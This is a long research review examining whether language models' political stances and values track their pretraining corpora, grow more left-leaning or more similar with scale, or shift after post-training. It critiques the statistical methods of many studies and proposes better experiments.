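The labels contain errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. The models also wrongly labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. That rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, since the models labelled only about 6% of them as political. But if they mislabelled even 2% of the neutral documents in Olmo 3's main corpus, those errors would make up about a third of the documents they counted as political. A second test,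 on documents from an Olmo corpus, could not detect this problem because it included no neutral documents.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by counting documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Depending on the corpus, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little evidence of an imbalance, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were in the left-leaning group, and the researchers counted only documents that the two models had labelled as left or right.

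### Stances on eight issues

The next step was to compare the text with the models' answers on eight policies, such as stronger environmental protection and tighter limits on migration. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The corpus's stance on a policy is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents).

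In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.54. On restricting migration, 459 documents were in favor and 533 were against, which gives a stance of −0.07.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances using 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries. People use these websites to see which parties agree with their answers to policy questions. One statement proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, for 2,160 answers per statement. A stance of 1 means the model always supports the policy, and −1 means it always opposes it.

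Across the eight policies, the stances of Olmo 3's base model correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining corpus. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia, but Pythia often failed to give a valid answer, and its result could be due to chance. The average over all seven pairs of models and datasets was 0.88, but five of them involved versions of Olmo 3 7B.

These high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may show only that the text and the models both lean left. The left usually supports four of the eight policies, and the right usually supports the other four. A model could take the left's side on all eight with equal strength, whatever its training text contained about each. Its stances would then correlate at 0.90 with the Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb, based on the document counts that Ceron and colleagues report. Falcon2's actual correlation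 with RefinedWeb is 0.88.

A stricter test would reverse the scores on the right's four policies, so that positive always meant left-leaning, and then check whether each model leans furthest left on the issues where its training text does. There are some hints that this happens. Stances on law and order were weak in most of the corpora and models. Pythia was the only model that slightly favoured restricting migration, and migration was the most evenly divided issue in its training text, the Pile. But migration was also the most evenly divided issue in RefinedWeb, and Falcon2, which was trained on it, opposed restrictions.

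The corpora are also too similar for a correlation to show which one a model learned from. Their stances correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matched its own corpus would match the others almost as well.

Correlation also does not measure the strength of a stance. If a model's stance on every issue were twice as strong as its corpus's, the correlation would still be 1. Convergence requires the model's stances to move closer to those of the people who wrote the corpus. Ceron and colleagues tested only one size in each of their three model families, so they could not examine whether this happens as models get larger.

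### Supreme Court cases

A second study offers better evidence that models pick up more than a general lean. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) asked eight post-trained models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, including one on whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had answered the same questions. The researchers searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case and used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the Court's ruling.

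The answers of two Olmo models correlated with their pretraining corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans. The match with Dolma seems to involve something more specific than leaning left on every case, which should have made the models' answers resemble those of Democrats.

This evidence has weaknesses. Most of the other models also correlated with Dolma, although only the Olmo models had trained on exactly that corpus. Llama's ratings of 80 sampled documents agreed only moderately with people's (a rank correlation of 0.68). Because a language model rated the text, any habits that language models share in reading legal questions could also have influenced both sides of the comparison.

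Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both models' opinions correlated with those in RedPajama, an approximation of their training data, but only the larger model's also correlated significantly with Democrats' opinions. Its correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats. This is a single pair of post-trained models, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of scale.

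### Changing the text

Correlations like these do not show that different text would have produced different opinions. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by varying the text. The researchers trained separate copies of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. Each copy then completed sentences based on survey questions, such as one about whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary".

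For each answer, the researchers divided the trained copy's probability by the original BERT's. They compared the result with the share of the outlet's audience that had chosen that answer in a Pew survey about a week later. The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for the original BERT's probabilities. The copies were more accurate for audiences that followed the news closely.

This is good evidence that a model's answers can follow its training text, but the people surveyed had read or watched the news rather than written it. Audiences tend to choose outlets that suit them, so their views are only a rough substitute for the journalists'. The result also depended on adding up the probabilities of synonyms, such as "required" for "necessary", and without this step the correlation was 0.190.

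A much simpler model that counts short word sequences reached only 0.237 after training on the same news. Chu and colleagues thought that the improvement from this model to BERT might continue with larger language models, which would mean that models converge toward an audience's opinions as they get larger. They did not test this.

### Seven models and the German parliament

Most studies of model size have instead tested whether larger models lean further left, without measuring their training text. The best known is probably *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025). It tested seven post-trained models on the 38 statements from the 2025 federal election edition of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice website. The models answered "yes", "neutral" or "no" to each statement in German and in English.

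Exler and colleagues scored a model's agreement with a party on each of the 38 statements as 1 if they gave the same answer, 0.5 if one of them was neutral, and 0 if they gave opposite answers. For each model, they averaged these scores by party and used the averages to divide the seats of an imaginary parliament among the five main parties. The model's score is the average left-right position of the seats, with the Left at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the AfD at 1.

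Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored an average of 9% to the left, compared with 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for larger models. The models' ranking by score also matched their ranking by size.

However, this score falls when a model answers inconsistently, even if its underlying preferences stay the same. Someone who answers "yes" or "no" at random agrees with every party about half the time, which gives a score near zero. In the following made-up example, two models have the same preferences, but the second answers at random half the time:

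| | Left | Social Democrats | Greens | Christian Democrats | AfD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 80% | 75% | 75% | 45% | 30% | 21% left |
| Half-random model | 65% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 40% | 12% left |

That difference makes up most of the gap Exler and colleagues found between their smallest and largest models. Neutral answers have a similar effect, and their number varied greatly with language. One of the 32-billion-parameter models gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Larger models generally follow questions more reliably, so they could appear further left without any change in their preferences.

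The choice of models also makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The two middle-sized models, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, were trained to reason before answering, while the others were not. Only Llama 2 and Llama 3 appeared in both a small and a large version. In both size groups, Llama 3 scored about 3 percentage points further left than the Llama 2 model of similar size, so something other than the number of parameters also affected the scores.

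Exler and colleagues put the real German parliament at 37% to the right, though applying their formula to the seats the parties won gives about 21%. By either figure, the larger models seem to have been further from German voters than the smaller ones. But the scales are not really comparable, because a voter chooses one party, while a model's agreement is spread over all five.

### Comparisons within model families

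Testing several sizes from one developer avoids some of these problems. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to post-trained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The test uses 62 statements to place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They ran it in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the instructions.

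In all three families, larger models were generally further left and more libertarian. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were partial exceptions. In Turkish, for example, the smaller Aya model was firmly on the authoritarian right. The larger one was closer to the centre but did not move left as it did in other languages.

Some of this trend may again arise because larger models' answers vary less from one wording to the next, which makes smaller differences between languages easier to detect. The smallest Qwen3 model's social scores differed significantly in 16 of the 91 language pairs, compared with 43 for the largest. The number of significant differences also rose with size in the other two families, even though larger models' positions in different languages were mostly closer together.

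Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, found no significant effect of model size. They asked 43 post-trained models questions from American surveys about immigration, abortion and other divisive subjects, repeating each question ten times. Their bias score runs from −1 for consistently Republican answers to 1 for consistently Democratic ones, and it shrinks toward zero when a model's answers vary. Of the 41 models with usable answers, 29 scored zero or above.

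The test was too weak to rule out a trend, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the studies that found one. Peng and colleagues could examine scale only among open models, because developers often keep the sizes of closed ones secret, and the percentages they report imply that the analysis included just 23 models. They also replaced each score with one of three labels: centre-right (below 0), centre-left (0 to 0.4) or left-leaning (above 0.4). Models scoring 0.01 and 0.39 would therefore have received the same label. Still, size made almost no difference for Gemma 2, which scored −0.37 with 9 billion parameters and −0.39 with 27 billion.

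Other ways of measuring political lean give mixed results. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarise equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. Summaries from larger Gemma 3 models leaned further right than those from the smallest. Summaries from smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, but those from the largest moved toward the centre-right. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models judged the sentiment of text about politicians, and the larger model showed stronger political bias in English. Models did not state their own opinions in either task, but the summaries at least show that larger models do not lean further left on everything.

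The evidence that most post-trained models are left of centre is stronger than the evidence for an effect of size. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes on parliamentary proposals with those of real parties and found that leading models were left-leaning or centrist. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) repeated the Political Compass Test in 300 ways. Most models were on the libertarian left on average, but their exact positions depended heavily on the language, instructions and answer format.

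### The same training text at three sizes

The closest existing test of whether political lean grows with model size when the training text stays the same comes from research on truthfulness. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) started with Pythia base models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They trained each as a reward model to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts after removing political content. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

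In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with model size. The Pile contains about two and a half times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, so we would expect this pattern if larger models absorbed its opinions more thoroughly.

However, the extra training makes other explanations possible. Larger models may have learned more about which political claims appear alongside scientific facts, and so treated those claims as more likely to be true. The left-leaning bias was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but the models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes. Fulay and colleagues found that differences in wording mostly did not explain the bias, and its cause remains unknown. Running the same test on the base models, before any training on truth, would have revealed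 more about whether models converge toward the views of the people who wrote their training data.

### Which countries' opinions models resemble

If default opinions follow the training text, they should resemble the opinions of people in countries where a lot of it was written. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. For each country, they compared people's answers with the probabilities that one of Anthropic's post-trained models assigned to the options.

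The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of its feedback came from North Americans, so either could explain the result. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This suggests that the similarity came from pretraining, though only for this one model.

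Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. The answers to the Russian questions, for example, were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. Answers that resembled American opinion most could still differ widely from it. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

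In their 2025 comparison of models with 66 countries, Liu and colleagues did find an effect of language. Switching the prompt to the language of a country's own questionnaire improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For Chinese questions, average alignment with China rose from 0.812 to 0.837 even though the prompt named no country. But the researchers asked the models for estimates rather than default opinions, so the language may simply have indicated whose views to estimate.

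DeepSeek-R1's estimates were closest to the United States (0.897), and Egypt was among the furthest countries (0.786). The model was not especially close to China, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found something similar in default answers. Luther and Brown gave eight models a 24-question survey about work and values, 50 times each, and compared the results with six countries. Five models, including two from DeepSeek, were closest to the United States, and the DeepSeek models were furthest from China.

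This suggests that training data matters more than where a company is based, but six countries are too few to identify whose values a model has. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, which is hard to explain by the amount of Iranian text on the web. Luther and Brown also found that DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to the United States than DeepSeek-V3 was, with total distances of 52 and 97. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from their training or from noise in the survey.

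Noise of this kind can be large. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated an earlier study that used ten questions to place models on a map of the world's cultures. They tested 12 models, varying the random seed, the description of the person answering, and the tone (neutral, friendly or combative). All ten models that answered enough questions were in the half of the map for cultures that emphasise self-expression, where most Western countries are. But changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other.

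They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(variation between random seeds + variation between prompts) ÷ variation between models.

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio exceeded 1, so researchers often cannot tell these models apart. But the ratio would also be high if all the models gave nearly the same answers, so it does not show that researchers cannot distinguish the models from the world's countries. The broad resemblance to Western countries is therefore better supported than any ranking of the models.

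The positions of the three Qwen2.5 models in the study do not shift steadily with size. On the map's vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, the models scored 3.77 with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.96 with 3 billion and −0.60 with 7 billion. Larger models were not always more reliable either. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen changed position least with tone of all the models.

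### The missing experiment

To test directly whether larger models converge toward the writers' views, researchers would need to train base models of several sizes on the same corpus, or find existing ones, and compare each model's stances with those in the corpus. None of these studies did this, but most of the materials are already available.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in the same order. Ceron and colleagues have already measured political stances in that data. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the smaller Pythia models come in ten versions that differ only in their random seeds, so researchers could check how much of a difference between sizes is due to chance. OLMo 2 is a newer option,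 which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Ceron and colleagues have sampled its corpus too. The 85 base models trained on DCLM would provide many more sizes, but researchers would first have to measure the opinions in DCLM.

Researchers could start by having each of these models write documents without a prompt, then use the same classifier on those documents and on the corpus. Classifier errors would then affect both in roughly the same way. Survey questions would be a worse starting point, since even Pythia-12B often gave invalid answers. The sample would have to be large, because few documents are political. Among about 175,000 documents from the Pile, only 992 took a side on restricting migration. A similar sample from a model would measure its stance to within about 0.06.

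The researchers should report the distance between the two stances rather than a correlation, because a growing lean is not the same as convergence. Suppose the corpus's stance on an issue is 0.40. Three possible results are:

| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to authors | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Growing lean | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| No effect of size | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

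Most studies of model size could not distinguish the first result from the second, because larger models are further left in both. In the second, the smallest model is to the right of its training text and the largest is equally far to the left.

The existing corpora all lean left, so it would also help to train models of each size on both an original corpus and an altered version. Removing half of the Pile's left-leaning documents, about 2% of all its documents, would halve the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 2.55 to about 1.3. If larger models follow their text more closely, the difference between models trained on the two versions should grow with size until it matches the difference between the corpora. The difference would stay the same if models lean further left as they grow whatever their text, because both sets would shift equally.

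Finally, the researchers could ask survey questions of whichever of the same base models can answer them reliably. If larger models write text that is closer to the corpus but their survey answers are no closer, they are learning the opinions of the people who wrote the corpus, and the survey question is leading them to answer as someone else.

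## Whether larger models agree more with one another

Researchers can compare models with each other without knowing anything about the people who wrote the training text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable models have more similar values, and called this utility convergence. The models could all be approaching the views in their shared training text, but they could also agree for several other reasons.

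### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including the gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually sampled each prompt ten times and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose the most informative ones.

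They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice that gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the chooser favours it. The utility of outcome *x* varies randomly from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². This gives

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If the mean utility of less poverty is 1 point above that of a kayak and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses less poverty 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69% of the time. Fitting means finding the values of μ and σ² that best reproduce the language model's choices.

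The list of mean utilities is the language model's utility vector. For two models with utilities *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ,

cosine similarity = sum of *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ ÷ √(sum of *u*ᵢ² × sum of *v*ᵢ²).

The cosine similarity between two models' utilities is 1 if the utilities are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It equals the ordinary correlation when each model's utilities average zero.

The main experiments covered 18 open and 5 proprietary models. Mazeika and colleagues ordered them by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so "scale" here means ability rather than parameters or compute. The cosine similarity between models' utilities rose substantially with MMLU score. Among models with similar scores, utilities also varied less at higher scores.

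### Less random answers

Measured agreement can rise even if no model's values change. Suppose that two models have the same underlying utilities, which have a variance of 1 across outcomes, and that each model's measured utilities also contain independent noise. The correlation between the two sets of measurements is

correlation = signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance).

If the noise variance is 1, the correlation is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. If a pair of larger models has the same values but a noise variance of 0.25, the correlation is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. A researcher who saw only the correlations would wrongly conclude that the values had converged.

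Asking each question many times removes only some of this noise, because a small model that misreads an outcome will misread it every time, and the error will go into its fitted utility.

Mazeika and colleagues' other results suggest that noise did fall. More capable models chose more consistently, and utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted the rest better. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models. Ranking the models by MMLU score may also partly rank them by how reliably they can pick between lettered options, which the forced choices require.

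Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater consistency as the emergence of real value systems. They may be right, since random answers alone would not make large models agree. But larger models could also agree more because they express more clearly the values that smaller models already had, or because they understand the questions better. Almost anyone who understands the options will prefer less poverty to an asteroid impact, so agreement on such pairs is weak evidence of agreement on contested values.

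Researchers could correct for noise by measuring each model's utilities twice, with different wordings, and dividing the correlation between two models by the geometric mean of their correlations with themselves. In the example above, this gives 0.5 ÷ 0.5 and 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which both equal 1, so the apparent convergence disappears. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each had very similar utilities across languages, wordings and answer labels, but the correction also requires results for the smallest models, which probably have the noisiest utilities.

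### Political clustering

Agreement on politics is harder to attribute to better reading, because people who understand a policy still disagree about it. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the forced choices with 150 proposals for US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B play more than 30 politicians and typical party members. They plotted the models and simulated figures on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The horizontal axis roughly separated left from right, and the language models were close together.

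How close they seem depends on how far apart the politicians are, and Llama may have exaggerated the politicians' differences. The correlation between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13, compared with 0.98 between Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of exaggeration in GPT-4o. In a European survey, left-wing respondents scored 0.03 points higher on hedonism than right-wing respondents, but the gap was 0.74 when GPT-4o played them.

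The map is still reasonable evidence that the models have similar politics, and it fits the many studies that place most post-trained models left of centre. But it does not show whether the models became more similar as they got larger.

### Agreement with each other and with the authors

Even if larger models agree more with one another, their views may be no closer to those of the people who wrote their training text. If two models each have a correlation of 0.9 with the writers' views, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. But two models could have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and none with the writers' views.

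A lack of agreement between large models trained on similar text would be evidence against convergence toward the views of the people who wrote it, while agreement would only leave convergence possible. If two models' views are uncorrelated, at least one model's views have a correlation of no more than 0.71 with those of the writers.

Models can become less alike while each gets closer to the text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia base models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they used five training runs that differed only in random seed and calculated the KL divergence between the runs' predictions on 4,662 tokens.

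The runs first became much more alike, because they were all learning little more than how common each word is. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, as the models started to use context, their predictions moved sharply apart, even though their loss kept falling. Larger models then slowly became more similar again, while the smallest models finished training about as far apart as they had started.

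We would expect the last phase if larger models trained on the same text approach the same distribution, so it supports a link between size and agreement in base models. However, all of these models are tiny by current standards, and they agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which opinions mostly depend on, than on words like "the" and "of".

### Other things that models share

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that pretraining on overlapping data helps drive utility convergence. This is plausible, and training data can express similar views without containing the same documents. Ceron and colleagues found closely correlated political stances in corpora that had no documents in common.

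But every model on Mazeika and colleagues' list is a chat model, so post-training could explain the agreement instead. Developers may use the same public collections of demonstrations, and they may also train their models to imitate the same chatbot's answers, which is called distillation. Even developers who share no data tend to want similar behaviour, such as avoiding harm and staying polite. Han and colleagues found that most of the 44 models they tested favoured benevolence and security over power and tradition, and they consider instruction and safety training the likely reason.

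One way to separate these causes would be to repeat the forced choices on base models. The closest evidence comes from research on why a chatbot gives similar answers when someone repeats a creative request. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that the answers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models were already very similar after training on demonstrations, and that later stages of post-training made them only slightly more so.

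To find out whether the demonstrations had caused this, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 of them, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the trained model still compared it to a river in 48% of cases. But a single demonstration that used a river made that comparison much more common. The model had evidently learned its most common metaphors in pretraining, and post-training amplified them.

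This supports Mazeika and colleagues' hypothesis, with two reservations. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor after only five to seven copies, and developers probably repeat their preferred positions on sensitive topics far more often. Fortier and colleagues' preliminary analysis found that how often an idea appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which answers a model would converge on. Models that start to converge in pretraining may therefore not necessarily converge on the most common view among web authors.

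*The One-Word Census* (2026) provides some evidence that post-training matters too. It collected one-word answers from 105 models, such as the name of a language or a dance. Within six companies' model lines, newer releases tended to give less unusual answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and unusualness. The correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance, when the analysis separated small models from flagships. One version of DeepSeek V3 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in only 7. The paper attributes such changes within a model line to post-training.

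### Similar representations, different answers

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers they compute while processing a sentence, become more alike as the models scale up. By analogy, Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models may also become more alike in how they evaluate outcomes.

However, models with similar representations can still respond differently. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) examined whether 16 models agree about which sentences are similar. The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences but about 0.10 when they counted only the closest neighbours. Models could therefore agree that two sentences are both about taxes but differ in how they treat a call for higher taxes and a call for lower ones.

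The similarity between models can also fall when they answer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Usama and Chang in which the similarity of models' representations was 0.875 before they committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards, out of a maximum of 1.

### Studies that point in different directions

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models' values, covering 106 models. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each model and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as tradition and self-direction. They scored about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on the same values. On a two-dimensional map of the results, proprietary models formed tight clusters and small open models were more scattered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised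 set of values.

The clusters were not close to any human population. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the models' average values rather than from how much their answers varied. If this is right, large models can agree with one another while remaining far from people, though Zhang and colleagues could not compare them with web authors. The tightness of the clusters is less certain, because UMAP, the mapping method they used, preserves which points are neighbours better than the distances between them.

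The values that models appear to share also depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' values were closest to those of people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction, but power was among the lowest-scoring values in Han and colleagues' study. The two studies tested different models, but part of the agreement within each study may come from models responding in the same way to that study's questions.

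Larger models could also agree because they are all approaching the same human answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Larger models were closer to people's judgements in all the main model families. The distance fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.10, so a tenfold increase in size cuts it by about 21%. Release date made no significant difference after the analysis controlled for size and reasoning.

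Other studies found no convergence, or found divergence. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested models using a theory that divides moral concerns into categories such as care, loyalty and authority. Models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and these differences grew with capability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found correlations near zero between the preferences generated by models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though its tests include choices among restaurants and products, which may have little to do with moral values. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen models with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters were both outliers, correlating weakly or negatively with some models from other companies.

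The choice of measure may account for some of this conflict. Han and colleagues had models rate how well 520 replies to everyday requests matched their own thoughts. Small models scored about the same on every value, while larger models in the same family had much more pronounced preferences. Made-up scores for two small and two large models illustrate what this can do:

| | Benevolence | Security | Power |
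|---|---|---|---|
| Small model 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Small model 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Large model 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Large model 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Whether the large models agree more than the small ones depends on the measure. The correlation rises from −0.50 between the small models to 0.97 between the large ones, which suggests strong convergence, but the straight-line distance also rises, from 0.24 to 0.49, which suggests divergence. The results differ because the large models rank the values in the same order but differ in how strongly they favor them.

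### Coherence and size

A utility vector summarizes a model's values well only if the model's choices are coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders" based on Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Each ladder has seven versions of an outcome, from worst to best. For example, a ladder about a new medicine could run from slight relief of symptoms to a complete cure. The study compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often when the outcome improves.

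The table gives the share of comparisons in which the three GPT-5.4 models met this standard at all seven steps:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models were more coherent with reasoning turned on, but the largest was less coherent than Mini with or without it. Across all 16 model configurations, scores ranged from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation makes small models more coherent, which would hide any effect of size.

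The test is stricter than Mazeika and colleagues' because a single small dip fails a model, but more lenient because a model that ignores the improvements and always makes the same choice passes. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed little from step to step, and with reasoning they showed a significant trend in only 58% of comparisons, against 87.4% for the base model. The base model may have scored low partly because the researchers used its exact probabilities, which reveal dips too small to appear in 20 answers.

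Coherence also depends on what changes between the options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to choices about saving people or animals. The average correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998, so models are almost perfectly coherent when the options differ only in the number saved.

Ajayi and colleagues reported results that weaken the claim that values become more coherent with size, but they did not measure whether models agree with each other. Under the noise explanation, in which coherence reflects less random answering, GPT-5.4 Mini should agree with other companies' models more than GPT-5.4 does.

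### Compressed preferences

Models can also appear to agree because each one leaves out most human disagreement. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used choices that 1,991 Chilean adults made between pairs of policy proposals. They gave nine models from three families a description of each person and had the models make the same 20 choices. They used the choices to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map. They also repeated parts of the experiment with French and Brazilian adults.

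The positions of the simulated people varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as those of the real ones. Larger models were not consistently better across the study's measures. When models make nearly the same choices for everyone, a few shared policy preferences can make two of them agree about thousands of simulated people. Models can also agree because of the order in which the proposals appear, since reversing it changed 12% to 31% of their choices. In the French and Brazilian tests, Gemma and Qwen models favoured the option labelled A, while the Ministral model favoured B.

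Some of the compression was unavoidable, because the descriptions contained little information about people's choices. On a set of Chilean choices kept aside for testing, always predicting the more popular proposal was right 67.9% of the time, and adding people's demographic details raised this only to 68.7%. Even a model with perfect information about Chilean opinion would place similar people close together if it had only these details about each person. The lack of information doesn't explain why the models matched only 53% to 61% of the same choices, which was worse than always predicting the more popular proposal.

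## Whether post-training replaces web authors' views with annotators' views

Post-training clearly changes the opinions a model gives. It is much harder to show that the new opinions are the annotators' own, because the main studies did not ask annotators the survey questions they asked models. Researchers have instead compared models with groups that resemble the annotators, or tracked a model's opinions across training stages.

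### OpenAI's tuned models

The idea that annotators' views take over owes much to Santurkar and colleagues. The base models in their 2023 study came closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback came closer to people who were liberal, wealthy and well educated. The following scores compare davinci, the full-sized GPT-3, with text-davinci-003, the most recent tuned model in the study:

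| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.090 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.069 |

The tuned model matched every group worse than davinci did. Its scores fell least for liberals and the wealthy, and only in that sense did it move toward them. OpenAI published little about how it made these models, so they may also differ in pretraining. AI21's tuned model showed no such shift and still matched moderates and people with low incomes best.

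Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, most of whom were young and had degrees. They also warn against concluding that their method recovers the annotators' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models.

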